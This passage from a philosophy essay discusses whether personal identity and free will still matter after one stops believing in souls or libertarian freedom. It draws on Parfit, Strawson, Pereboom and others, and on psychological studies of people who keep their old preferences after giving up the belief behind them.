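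Hidalgo gives up on Parfit's reply too quickly. Parfit says that anyone who knew the facts about continuity and grasped the concept of a person could work out the facts about identity, provided they were not mistaken about what kind of thing a person is. So he can accept that the absence of souls is an empirical discovery, and claim only that the questions about identity that remain after it are conceptual. Suppose people once believed that a spirit lived in every copse. They would need evidence to learn that there were no such spirits, but after that, anyone who knew all about a copse's trees would have nothing more to learn about the copse.

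Kowalczyk has a better objection. The facts about bodies and minds seem compatible with there being no persons who last through time, so something has to connect those facts to facts about persons. If the connection were only linguistic, our words would bring persons into existence, and words can't create things. Kowalczyk thinks, as Johnston once did, that there could be ordinary facts about persons that are neither linguistic nor about souls.

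This objection shows that Parfit hasn't proved his restricted principle applies to persons in general. But the two brain operations look as similar as they did before. If the second patient dies and the first doesn't, we should be able to say what the second has lost besides a particular order of surgery, and without souls it is unclear what that could be. So Parfit seems to be right about cases like this one, although identity might still matter in others.

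Even if every step of the argument from below works, it shows at most that only the facts that make up identity can matter, which is also true if none of them does. The argument can therefore show that identity itself doesn't matter, but it can't show that Relation R does.

### The Buddhist version

Hidalgo thinks reductionists can avoid Johnston's objections by adopting a more radical view, which he takes from Mark Siderits's interpretation of Buddhist philosophy. On this view, nothing with parts ultimately exists. A whole can't be identical to its parts, because it is one and they are many. If it were distinct from them, it would still seem to get all its properties from them, so we would have no need to suppose that it exists too.

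Persons have parts, so they don't ultimately exist either. But it is still "conventionally" true that they exist, because talking as if they did is useful. Someone who thinks of the person who will suffer tomorrow as herself will look after her health and save for retirement, and someone who expects to be punished may decide not to commit a crime. Hidalgo compares this with theories of disease. Germ theory also refers to things with parts, but it leads to better treatment than the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids, so we should adopt it. We should choose conventions by how much suffering they prevent. If so, personal identity has only instrumental value.

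According to the Abhidharma school of Buddhist philosophy, the only things that ultimately exist are dharmas, which are simple items such as particular instances of wetness, heat or pleasantness. One kind of dharma, *vedanā*, is the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral feeling of an experience.

Hidalgo uses this theory to answer Johnston in two ways. First, he says that step 2 of the argument from below never applies, because if wholes don't exist, no fact ever consists in others. This isn't enough, because a critic can still ask how anything could matter if only dharmas exist, a question Hidalgo raises himself. His second answer is better. He says that pain is a dharma and is bad in itself, so at least one basic constituent of the world matters. In support, he asks us to imagine our lives with the same friendships, knowledge and achievements but no pleasure. Nearly everyone would think such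 a life much worse.

Hidalgo's defense is weakest in its claim that pain is a basic constituent of the world. Someone who thinks pain is the activity of nerve fibers will say that it has parts like everything else, and an illusionist such as Frankish or Kammerer will deny that there is any such simple feeling. The defense works only for someone who accepts a good deal of disputed metaphysics. Hidalgo himself claims only that Buddhist reductionism handles these particular objections better than Parfit's does, and he says it may have other problems.

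This view is also in some tension with Buddhist tradition. Many texts warn against pleasure, and commentators praise a meditative state in which all mental activity stops, including pleasure. Hidalgo replies that other texts praise the pleasures of meditation, and that the state without experience could still be good if avoiding suffering matters more than pleasure.

If Hidalgo is right, a former believer in souls still has a reason to prevent her own future pain, because pain is bad. But she has the same reason to prevent anyone else's, as Perry also thought.

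### Should the traveler pay for the ship?

These views differ on how the man should get to Mars. The values in the table are based on the earlier numbers and cover only his special concern for his own future.

| View | Ship | Scanner | What he should give up to take the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souls exist, and the scanner loses them | 100 | 9 | Up to 91 |
| Relation R justifies concern (Moderate Claim) | 100 | About 99 | Very little |
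| Only a further fact could justify concern (Extreme Claim) | About 0 | About 0 | Nothing |
| Survival still matters and requires the same brain (argument from above) | 100 | Far below 100 | A great deal |

Parfit recommends near indifference. He thinks that a mild preference for the ship can be rational, like wanting to keep one's original wedding ring instead of an exact copy, but that paying much more for it would be irrational. A traveler who fears that the scanner will leave out something essential about him is afraid of losing what no ship could carry either. (If the machine often failed and produced people quite unlike the travelers, that would of course be a good reason to take the ship.)

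The Extreme Claim leads to almost the same choice, so we can't infer which claim the traveler accepts from the journey he takes. We would learn more by telling him that the machine on Mars is broken and will build nobody. If he accepts the Moderate Claim, he will refuse to press the button, since he would lose nearly everything he cares about in survival. If he accepts the Extreme Claim, he may still refuse for the sake of his wife or an unfinished book, but he has no special reason to refuse for his own sake.

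The hardest test for near indifference is another kind of malfunction. In Parfit's story, a new scanner leaves the traveler's body intact but damages his heart, so he will die on Earth within days while his copy on Mars lives for another forty years. Parfit thinks this is about as good for the man on Earth as ordinary survival. He compares it to taking a sleeping pill that leaves someone awake for an hour he will later forget. Few people fear that hour. But the man on Earth can talk to his copy over a video link, and he knows that when his heart fails, the copy will feel nothing. He may well think he is about to die, even if he doesn't believe in souls.

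A traveler who argues from above can keep a strong preference for the ship. Johnston held that ordinary practices don't depend on any grand theory of what a person is, so someone who stops believing in souls can go on caring about survival as before. If survival requires the same brain, the traveler survives the ship but not the scanner. Kowalczyk notes, however, that Johnston also thought it was in some sense up to us whether we survive such a machine. A preference that depends on how people choose to think of themselves could disappear once their neighbors have used the scanner and come home apparently unharmed.

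Johnston later moved much closer to the view that special concern is lost. *Selfless Persons* (Baker, 2015) describes Johnston's argument in *Surviving Death* that there are no lasting selves, and that special concern for one's own self is therefore irrational. Baker agrees that there are no selves but thinks there are persons, each with a first-person perspective that nobody can explain in impersonal terms. On that view, whether the man on Mars is the traveler may be a real question that no information about cells or memories can settle. The traveler would then have a reason to prefer the ship, and asking people who had used the scanner wouldn't tell him whether it was safe, because they would all say it was.

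For Buddhist reductionists, the choice between ship and scanner matters less than which convention people adopt about the man who arrives. They could treat him as a stranger, which would leave him without a job, marriage or house and the traveler's creditors without their money. Treating him as the traveler would let him keep all three and make him pay the debts, and would probably cause less suffering. That might no longer hold if a scanner failed to destroy the original, because two men could then claim the same house.

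## Free will: abandon, revise or keep the practice

A person who stops believing in souls still has memories, plans and a body to care about. Similarly, a person who stops believing in libertarian free will still weighs reasons, resists temptation or gives in to it, and acts on their decisions. On the new view, they lack a power to choose that no prior cause settles and that makes them the true source of their acts. Philosophers disagree about whether to abandon the idea of free will or revise it, and some doubt there is any fact about which response is correct.

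The disagreement matters most for punishment. Suppose a man robs a woman and goes to prison for five years. She wants him to suffer because he deserves it, and she strictly prefers this to his suffering equally without deserving it. In her view, whether he deserves it depends on whether he had libertarian free will. If his genes and upbringing settled what he would do, then to her his five years in prison are not justice and only add to the misery in the world.

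She may lose more than this one preference. Suppose she values the harm to the robber at −5, the protection of other people at 3, and his deserved suffering at 6. Spending the five years in a secure hostel instead would protect people equally well and harm him less (−1), but it would also give him less of the suffering he deserves (1).

| Option | Value if he deserves to suffer | Value if he doesn't |
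|---|---|---|
| Prison | −5 + 3 + 6 = 4 | −5 + 3 = −2 |
| Secure hostel | −1 + 3 + 1 = 3 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Release | 0 | 0 |

If she removes the points for desert and changes nothing else, prison falls from first place to last.

### The Basic Argument

Many arguments against free will begin with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Galen Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) presents an argument that does not depend on whether determinism is true. Strawson argues against "true" moral responsibility, the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that eternal torment could be a just punishment and eternal bliss a just reward. People can believe in this kind of responsibility without believing in heaven or hell. Strawson imagines someone on the way to buy a cake with their last ten-pound note who passes a person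 collecting for Oxfam. Standing on the steps of the shop, the shopper feels that what to do next is entirely up to them.

In a shortened form, his Basic Argument runs:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her desires, values and character.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
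3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. She could make that choice only if she already had some preferences or ideals to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must also have chosen those preferences or ideals, using still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ever truly responsible for anything.

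Adding chance doesn't seem to help. Robert Kane holds that people make themselves who they are through hard choices, such as those between duty and desire, when the outcome of their efforts of will is not fixed in advance. Strawson asks why someone whose effort turns out well isn't merely lucky. Suppose two people with exactly the same character make the same effort to return a lost wallet, and one returns it while the other keeps it. Nothing about either of them before the choice explains the difference. Libertarians are still working on this problem. The program of the Center for the Philosophy of Freedom's *Workshop on Freedom and Responsibility* (2025) included a talk by Mark Balaguer called "A New Response to the Luck Objection".

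Others suppose that a self, separate from a person's character, considers the inclinations that come from that character and then decides. But this self also decides as it does because of the way it is, so the regress starts again.

The second step is the most disputed. Compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, hold that the robber is responsible unless he acted under a threat, an obsession, a hypnotist's command or something similar. Strawson accepts that people can be responsible in this sense but denies that it makes any punishment ultimately just. He thinks punishing the robber for what he did is exactly as just as punishing him for the natural color of his hair.

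That comparison overlooks that the robber might have listened to a good reason not to rob anyone, whereas no reason could have changed his hair. Strawson can answer that the robber didn't choose how well he listens to reasons. But they disagree about whether he needs to have chosen this, and common sense doesn't settle it. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that ordinary ideas about responsibility both support the second step and contradict it. For example, people often soften toward a violent man when they learn about his childhood, but they also blame cruel people without asking how they became cruel. The Basic Argument is therefore strong against a kind of responsibility that could justify hell, but weaker against the claim that the robber deserves anything at all.

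If the argument works, the power the woman cared about is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* describes other skeptics who accept that people could have had this power but think our best theories of the world give strong reasons to doubt that they have it. On their view, she can imagine a robber who really deserved to suffer and prefer that robber's punishment to the actual one. If Strawson is right, she is comparing the actual punishment with something that could never happen.

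### Punishing without desert

Derk Pereboom, a leading skeptic, would stop holding people responsible in the sense of basic desert. In this sense, someone deserves punishment simply for what he did, whether or not punishing him would do any good. Pereboom's reason, as the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains, is that people do what they do, and are the way they are, ultimately because of factors beyond their control.

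Pereboom keeps much of ordinary blame. According to *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too*, he thinks blame can still aim at protection, reconciliation and moral formation, and that people who respond to reasons are answerable for what they do. The woman can ask the robber why he did it, tell him what was wrong with his reasons and demand that he change. If he is dangerous, Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, another skeptic, would treat him somewhat like a person in quarantine. Someone who carries a deadly disease has done nothing wrong, but others may isolate him to protect themselves, as long as they make him no worse off than safety requires. In the example, this means choosing the hostel.

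The strongest argument for this response is that prison does serious harm, and anyone who inflicts serious harm should have a good justification. If nobody has basic desert, "he deserves it" doesn't justify the harm.

It also has drawbacks. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, notes that Pereboom and Caruso try to base the quarantine model on the right of self-defense instead of total benefits, largely because a policy aimed only at benefits might let the state lock up people who haven't done anything yet, or use one person for the sake of others. But we also quarantine people who haven't harmed anyone, so self-defense alone doesn't clearly rule out preventive detention.

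Rejecting free will may also undermine morality as a whole. Kant connected free will and morality with deserving punishment, and *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* argues that most people do something similar. Since skeptics rely heavily on ordinary intuitions, they may not be entitled to ignore the ones that tie morality to free will. Pereboom can reply that robbery is wrong because of what it does to the victim, whether or not the robber was the ultimate source of his choice.

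Pereboom gives up the practice but doesn't entirely eliminate the value. He has allowed that people might deserve blame if they caused their own choices without anything earlier causing them to do so, but he thinks we have no good evidence that anyone does. If such evidence appeared, he would have a reason to take basic desert seriously again. So his position is closer to keeping the value while refusing to harm people on the basis of a power they probably lack.

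### A close neighbor of free will

Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), agreed that the ordinary idea of free action conflicts with determinism. But he thought that a nearby idea does not, and that people can use it for the purposes that matter to them, such as judging responsibility and punishment and guiding their attitudes to what others do. A natural candidate is acting on one's own reasons without compulsion. Like Lewis's imperfect deservers of a name, it is close enough for most purposes. A judge who used this idea would still excuse a bank clerk who opened the safe at gunpoint and convict the man holding the gun.

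Manuel Vargas makes the same kind of change more openly. He thinks the ordinary idea of free will has a libertarian part and that we should deliberately remove it. *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility* (2005) argues that this "moderate revisionism" has advantages over the standard theories on both sides. *Revisionism about Free Will* (2009) adds a moral objection to libertarianism, which is that judges who impose severe punishments because they think people have libertarian free will are harming people on weak evidence. His book *Building Better Beings* (2013) justifies praise and blame by their role in making people better at noticing and responding to moral reasons.

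In *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, McCormick distinguishes two tests that a revised idea of responsibility must pass. It must still be about responsibility rather than a new subject, and it must justify the practice of holding people responsible. She thinks revisionists can pass the first test but have a serious problem with the second.

The woman's numbers show why the second test is hard. Suppose she transfers a fraction q of the old value of desert to the fact that the robber acted on his own reasons. Prison is then worth −2 + 6q and the hostel 2 + q, so she prefers prison to the hostel only if q is greater than 0.8, and prison to release only if q is greater than one third. To keep her old ranking, she has to think that a robber who acted on his own reasons, but wasn't their ultimate source, deserves more than 80% of the suffering she once thought he deserved.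 Neither Jackson's proposal nor Vargas's specifies what q should be. If the point of blame is to make people more responsive to moral reasons, as Vargas thinks, she also has to ask whether prison does this better than the hostel, though making him more responsive was never part of her reason for wanting the robber to suffer.

### Keeping the practice as it is

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, thought this search for a justification was a mistake. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he observed that someone who steps on your hand may hurt you just as much by accident as out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. An excuse shows that there was no ill will, or that the person can't take part in ordinary relationships, as with a small child or someone with severe delusions. Determinism doesn't show either of these things about people in general, and the robber still meant to frighten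 the woman even if something caused him to mean it.

According to Pamela Hieronymi's book *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, P. F. Strawson's central argument is that determinism, if true, is true of everything, and so can't show that holding people responsible is unjustified. But a fact that is true of everyone can still discredit a practice. Nobody has ever made a pact with the devil, for example, and that discredits every witch trial. Strawson needs to add that resentment doesn't depend on belief in libertarian free will the way witch trials depended on belief in such pacts.

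This is plausible for resentment, since people resent contempt without first forming a view about its causes. It is less plausible for the woman, who wanted the robber to suffer only if he was the true source of his choice. P. F. Strawson's argument gives her good reason to think she can go on resenting the robber. She would need a further argument to conclude that he deserves to spend five years in prison instead of the hostel.

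Saul Smilansky agrees with the skeptics that nobody has libertarian free will, but he thinks it is fortunate that most people believe in it. In his view, the difference between a deliberate robbery and an accident is real, and a decent society has to take it seriously. People might find that hard if they fully understood that nobody is ultimately responsible for being the kind of person who robs. They might become less careful to avoid punishing the innocent, or feel less remorse. Smilansky doesn't propose deceiving anyone, since the illusion already exists and, he thinks, often does good. Whether people who lose it behave worse is an empirical question.

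He also objects to the hostel. If the robber doesn't deserve to suffer, society owes him something for taking away his freedom, so it should make the hostel as pleasant as possible. But a very pleasant hostel won't deter anyone. With the harm to the robber still at −1, the hostel is better than release only if its protection is worth more than 1 point.

Smilansky's response is hard to adopt for anyone who has already seen through the illusion, and so is Olson's advice that error theorists keep their moral beliefs in daily life. Galen Strawson suggests that this may take no effort, because he thinks the sense of being truly responsible survives in everyday life even after someone accepts the Basic Argument. He also thinks people might want to protect it. In *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, an interview, he says that the impossibility of free will is certain but adds, "I can't really accept it myself".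 But he also mentions a 1994 article in which Smilansky explored the moral advantages of admitting the truth.

The five responses preserve different parts of the old ranking of punishments:

| Response | A free robber's suffering over an identical unfree robber's | Punishing the robber over punishing a bystander | Punishing a deliberate robber over one who acted under threat | Prison over the hostel |
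|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereboom | Kept in principle, but no robber is free | Usually kept, for protection and reform | Usually kept, for the same reasons | Lost |
| Jackson | A tie, if both acted on their own reasons | Kept | Kept | Kept only if the neighbor carries enough desert |
| Vargas | A tie, if both acted on their own reasons | Kept | Kept | Kept only if prison does more to improve people's responses to moral reasons |
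| P. F. Strawson | A tie, if both showed the same ill will | Kept | Kept | Unsettled, since resentment doesn't fix a sentence |
| Smilansky | Kept by people who still have the illusion | Kept | Kept | Kept by people who still have the illusion |

All five responses usually give the right result about the bystander. They disagree most over the choice between prison and the hostel, which protect people equally well and differ only in how much the robber suffers.

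### Does "free will" refer to anything?

Someone who thinks free will doesn't exist and someone who thinks it isn't what we thought may agree about everything the robber did, what caused it and how well he could respond to reasons, and seem to disagree only about words. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle between the world wars, thought the entire problem came from confusing the laws of nature, which describe what happens, with the laws of a state, which compel people. In an essay in Bonicalzi and De Caro's *The History and Philosophy of Free Will* (2025), Sofia Bonicalzi returns to his claim that free will is a pseudo-problem. Schlick's diagnosis fits some arguments from determinism, but not the Basic Argument, which doesn't assume that anything compels anyone.

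A more promising suggestion is that the answer depends on how words refer. On a descriptive theory such as Lewis's, a word refers to whatever fits the usual description well enough. On a causal-historical theory, someone first applies a word to a thing or kind of thing and others learn it from earlier speakers, so the word keeps its reference even if everyone's beliefs about the thing are badly wrong. Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, gives the example of whales, which people once thought were fish. Biologists corrected that belief without concluding that there are no whales, whereas chemists concluded that there is no phlogiston.

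In 1996 Mark Heller applied the causal-historical theory to free will, using an example from Hilary Putnam. If all the animals we call cats turned out to be robots controlled by Martians, we could conclude that cats are robots rather than that there are no cats. Similarly, "free will" might refer to whatever is really going on in standard examples of free action. *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will* (Turner 2013) develops a similar argument from a different theory, on which words mean what an ideal interpreter would take them to mean. If arguments like these are right, even discovering that determinism is true wouldn't give us a reason to think that people never act freely.

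So the case for elimination needs a premise about language:

1. The ordinary theory of free will is badly mistaken.
2. Terms from badly mistaken theories refer to nothing.
3. So "free will" refers to nothing, and free will doesn't exist.

Someone who accepts the causal-historical theory can accept the first premise, reject the second and conclude that free will exists. The same disagreement arose over whether beliefs and desires exist. Stephen Stich had argued that they might not, because the everyday theory of the mind is so inaccurate. William Lycan replied that the word "belief" could still refer to a real brain state that everyday psychology describes badly.

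Stich then tried to find out which theory of reference was right. According to Cohnitz's *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* (2007), Stich told people what Democritus believed about atoms, or Mendel about genes, and what modern science holds. He then asked whether the earlier thinker was referring to the same things as modern scientists. After about a hundred responses, people agreed so little that he dropped the project. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he concluded that there is no single correct account of reference. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Stich and His Critics*, he inferred that there is no correct answer about whether to eliminate beliefs either.

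Later experiments added to the doubt. *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) discusses a story by the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which the mathematician Gödel stole his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. Suppose John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. Most philosophers say that when John uses the name "Gödel", he is talking about the thief and not Schmidt, which supports the causal-historical theory. But when the researchers gave versions of the story to American and Hong Kong students, the Americans were more likely to give that answer. The paper argues that philosophers should stop drawing large conclusions from theories of reference.

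There is also a gap in the reasoning. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, point out that the step from "the word refers to nothing" to "the thing doesn't exist" uses the principle that

something is an F if and only if "F" refers to it.

The principle needs an argument, even though it looks obvious. If reference is the relation in the descriptive theory, someone has to show that the principle is true of that relation, and the same applies to the relation in the causal-historical theory. When the two theories give different answers, at most one of them can be right, and Bishop and Stich know of no attempt to show which.

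Cohnitz defends such arguments on the grounds that we could test a theory of reference on the many words everyone agrees about, then use it to decide the few hard cases. This is a reasonable reply if people agree about enough cases and the theory treats the hard ones in the same way. But it helps little with "free will" if ordinary speakers switch between two ways of referring.

### Nichols's answer

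Shaun Nichols argues in *Bound* (2015) that the ordinary idea of free will contains a serious error. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Bound*, by May, explains that Nichols thinks people develop their idea of choice in a world they assume to be indeterministic. But Nichols also argues that people interpret the same term descriptively in some sentences and causal-historically in others, citing experiments suggesting that they do. Galen Strawson and Vargas can therefore both be right if each is interpreted charitably. Strawson's claim that free will doesn't exist is then descriptive, since he means that nothing fits the ordinary description, while Vargas's claim that free will isn't what we thought is causal-historical.

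A reviewer in Metapsychology finds this a rather strained attempt to have it both ways. But two people can use one word differently and both say something true without contradicting each other. The difficulty is that their agreement doesn't settle how to treat the robber.

Caruso argues that Nichols should accept elimination on either theory. On the causal-historical theory, it matters what people first used "free will" to refer to, and Caruso thinks it was the experience of acting freely. A truck driver may reach his destination with no memory of steering, and people move the pointer on a Ouija board without feeling that they are doing it. Caruso thinks that if all our actions were like that, nobody would have introduced the idea of free will, even if we still responded to reasons. But he and Nichols both think we experience our choices as free in the libertarian sense. If that experience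 is an illusion, "free will" never referred to anything real.

McCormick has two good replies. First, if the original speakers picked out free will by its libertarian character, then Caruso is using a description to fix the reference, which the causal-historical theory was supposed to avoid. Second, even if the first attempt to give the term a reference failed, later speakers could attach it to something real, since there is no reason people should get only one attempt.

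### From words to values

Nichols suggests that people's practical interests can decide which way of referring to adopt. McCormick uses this idea to argue that one way may be better than the other. She imagines Anne, a village healer in Salem during the witch trials. A scholar of traditional medicine might use "witch" for people with Anne's kind of knowledge and truly say that Anne is a witch. Anne's friends might use it for people who have a pact with Satan and truly say that there are no witches. Since the scholar's usage could get Anne killed, he should give it up.

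McCormick thinks denying free will is riskier than affirming it. Her example is Vlad, a ruler whose troops bomb hospitals and assault civilians on his orders. One of his victims, Yulia, tells a war crimes tribunal that he acted freely and is to blame. His lawyers answer that he didn't choose his genes or his brutal upbringing. If the tribunal accepts their argument, McCormick says, it will seem to confirm the low value that Vlad placed on Yulia's life. She argues that protecting victims matters more than avoiding harm that wrongdoers may not deserve, so we should use "free will" in a sense that makes "free will exists" true.

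The tribunal owes Yulia an answer, but it could give one without claiming that Vlad deserves to suffer for its own sake. It could declare that he understood what he was doing, condemn his actions, confine him for life and make him pay for what he destroyed. Pereboom's kind of blame allows for most of this. McCormick's case is a good argument for holding Vlad responsible in some sense, but a weaker one for making him suffer more than protection and condemnation require.

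She also bases how people should use the term "free will" on what they should care about. So if concern for victims is the reason to adopt a meaning on which Vlad has free will, his having free will in that sense isn't a further reason for that concern.

Suppose linguists proved that the causal-historical theory of reference is correct and that "free will" has always referred to the ability to act on reasons. The woman could then truly say that the robber acted of his own free will. But she wanted him to suffer because he was the ultimate source of his choice, and the proof would not make him any more the source of it. If the linguists proved instead that "free will" refers to nothing, the robber would still differ from a man who acted with a gun to his head, and she would have the same reasons as before to treat them differently.

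She therefore can't use a theory of reference to decide what to care about. Such a theory doesn't settle whether someone who acts on his own reasons can deserve to suffer for it, which people can debate without using the words "free will". The ambiguity of a word doesn't show that such moral questions have no correct answers, though philosophers may disagree about whether they do. Whatever the term means, if she thinks nobody could be the ultimate source of a choice, she can't justify the robber's extra suffering by claiming that he was.

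What "free will" refers to matters more to someone who never had a particular theory of it and wanted to respect whatever other people mean by it. It also matters in law. If a statute makes a will valid only when a person signs it "of his own free will", a judge has to know what those words refer to before deciding who inherits. A descriptive reading that required ultimate responsibility would make every will invalid, so there is strong reason to think the lawmakers meant something else.

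## What people do when they stop believing in the difference

Death seemed less bad to Parfit after he stopped believing in a further fact about personal identity. Smilansky feared that people who stopped believing in libertarian free will might behave worse. Psychologists have studied people who reject such a difference, and others who have just read that it doesn't exist.

The old preference often persists, for any of four reasons. Suppose a man buys vitamin C extracted from fruit. He learns that the synthetic kind is the same molecule, and he keeps paying $2 more for the natural one.

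| Why he still pays | In his case | What should change his choice |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't fully believe the new view | He suspects that the chemists have missed something | Better evidence that the tablets are the same |
| He wanted something else all along | He likes supporting fruit growers | A synthetic brand that gives the growers his $2 |
| Habit or emotion has outlasted his belief | A factory tablet feels wrong, though he thinks the feeling is silly | Time and practice |
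| He cares about history or origin | He wants a tablet that came from a fruit | Learning that this one came from a factory |

As with the ceremony for securing a soul, a little doubt can be enough to support a preference. If there is a 5% chance of a benefit worth $40, $2 is a fair price for it. So an experimenter who tells people that two things are identical also has to find out whether they believe it. People who care about origin can keep their preference without any doubt, since identical tablets can still have different histories.

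### Natural products and copied toys

Two studies from 2004 come close to this example. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues asked undergraduates and a representative sample of American adults about natural and artificial versions of foods and medicines. Many people preferred the natural version, especially of foods, and often gave health as their reason. When told that both versions were equally healthy or effective, the great majority of these people still preferred the natural one, and a majority did even when told the two were chemically identical. Rozin's team concluded that a substantial part of the preference is moral or aesthetic.

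The results count against the idea that people want natural food only for their health, but people may still doubt that the natural and synthetic products are identical. People who hear that a natural and a synthetic vitamin are chemically identical still tend to think the natural one is safer, which they could hardly do if they fully accepted the description. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* found that adults sometimes rate natural products above artificial ones that are better. The preference also depends on what people believe the products do. People usually favor natural products more for preventing an illness than for curing one, but the pattern reverses when researchers describe the natural products as riskier and more potent. A better test would ask people how sure they are that the two products are identical and look only at those who are certain.

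Experiments with children give clearer evidence that people care about an object's history. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, showed young children a machine that seemed to copy any object. It was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen put in the duplicate. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the children were three to six years old, and a quarter of them refused to let the machine copy the toy they took to bed every night. Most of the others wanted the original back. They were more willing to accept a copy of a toy they merely liked.

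A second experiment partly tests whether the children just thought the machine made poor copies. Six-year-olds saw a metal goblet and an apparent copy of it. Those who heard that the goblet was special because it was made of a precious metal thought the copy was worth just as much. Those who heard that it had once belonged to the Queen thought the original was worth more. So the children trusted the machine to copy the metal, and they were right not to credit the copy with the royal connection, because the Queen had never owned it.

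However, the children may have been thinking about more than history. Hood and Bloom suggest that they attribute an invisible essence to special objects, as some adults seem to when they are reluctant to touch a murderer's belongings. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom used a similar machine to "duplicate" a live hamster. Children of five and six thought that the copy shared more of the original's physical properties than its memories. Scientific American reports that about half of them doubted that the two hamsters shared memories, and about 70% doubted it when the original had a name.

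A child who thinks her blanket has something like a mind may believe that the machine failed to copy that mind. She would then be mistaken about the blanket. An adult can accept that a copy of a painting matches the original in every present respect and still want the canvas the artist touched, without making any such mistake. We can't tell from Hood and Bloom's results which of these attitudes the children had. The children also hadn't given up any belief, so the experiments show only how an attachment to one particular thing works before a person has a theory about it.

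### Monks and nuns who deny the self

Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns learn and explicitly accept a doctrine that denies a lasting self and the difference it would make. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues compared monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. They expected the monastics to fear death less and be more generous.

The monastics professed the doctrine. The researchers asked 520 people, 60 of them monastics, how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Across the three periods, the Americans averaged 79 and the monastics 6. Every monastic answered zero for five years ahead. On a seven-point scale of belief in an unchanging core self, the Americans averaged 5.5 and the monastics 1.7. Of the monastics, 95% said they coped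 with the thought of death by reminding themselves that no self stays the same anyway.

It doesn't seem to have worked. In a larger sample of nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, the researchers measured fear of self-annihilation with statements such as "Dying 1 year from now frightens me because of the destruction of personality". The monastics averaged 5.7 out of 7, and the other groups averaged between 3.0 and 3.6. On the full questionnaire, which also covered other fears, such as the consequences for family and friends, the monastics were about as afraid as most of the other groups.

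The monastics were also less generous. The researchers asked people to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months. A single dose of medicine could give them another six months, or it could go to a stranger with the same disease and extend that person's life by between a month and more than five years. 72% of the monastics kept the medicine however much the stranger would gain, compared with 34% of the Hindus, 31% of the nonreligious Americans and 26% of the American Christians.

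Nichols and colleagues doubt that the monastics are insincere. They suggest that memory and imagination produce a sense of being the same person that argument doesn't affect. The Tibetan saint Milarepa, for example, describes finding his mother's bones years earlier and being overcome with grief, and he plainly writes as the man it happened to. Buddhist philosophers themselves recognize the problem, and distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which reflection can remove, from an innate sense of self that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

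Incomplete belief and emotional habit together would explain a fear of death equal to everyone else's, but not why the monastics fear self-annihilation more. Nichols and colleagues suggest the doctrine may have removed the belief in a self that passes from one life to the next, but not the sense of a self within this life. Death would then end the only self the monastics feel they have. They believed in an afterlife as much as the other groups did, so on this account they must think of whoever is reborn as someone else.

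That is plausible but untested. The study compared different groups at one time, so it can't show that learning the doctrine made anyone more afraid. People who enter monasteries may differ from those who don't, or may think about death more often. The medicine was imaginary, and some monastics may have kept it because they believed they would do more good with six months than a stranger would. The study also covered only one Buddhist tradition. Still, it is good evidence that people can sincerely believe there is no lasting self, take comfort in that belief, and remain very afraid of losing their self.

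Something similar happens when people leave a religion. In 2021 the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues compared current believers, former believers and people who had never been religious, in several countries. On many measures of religious thinking, feeling and behavior, the former believers fell between the other two groups, which the researchers call "religious residue". All four explanations could apply here. A woman who has left her church but still helps at its food bank every Tuesday may not be sure there is no God. She may have wanted to feed people all along, she may be used to going, or she may value the food bank because her grandmother founded it. Researchers can't tell which of these is true of her from an average over thousands of people.

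### Free will and cheating

Experimenters have tried to change people's belief in free will. Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, had students read one of two passages from Francis Crick's book *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, one rejecting free will and the other neutral. Zwaan (2013) describes the test that followed in a blog post of the same title about an attempt to repeat the experiment. The students had to add and subtract long strings of numbers in their heads. The experimenter told them that, because of a programming glitch, the answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Letting it appear counted as cheating. The students who had read the passage against free will cheated more often.

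The result became famous, but the experiment had only 30 participants and counted even students who forgot to press the space bar as cheats. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three failed attempts to repeat the work, but two of them describe the same project. That project, Buttrick and colleagues' *Many Labs 5* study (2020), tested whether an earlier replication had failed because the passage was hard to understand and the measure of belief was unreliable. The researchers randomly assigned 621 people to the earlier procedure or an improved one. Neither produced a clear effect on cheating. But the passages didn't measurably change anyone's belief in free will, so we can't tell from this project what people do when they lose that belief.

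In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues report five more studies, which largely failed as replications. They also found it harder to change people's belief in free will than earlier work had suggested.

### Prison for its own sake

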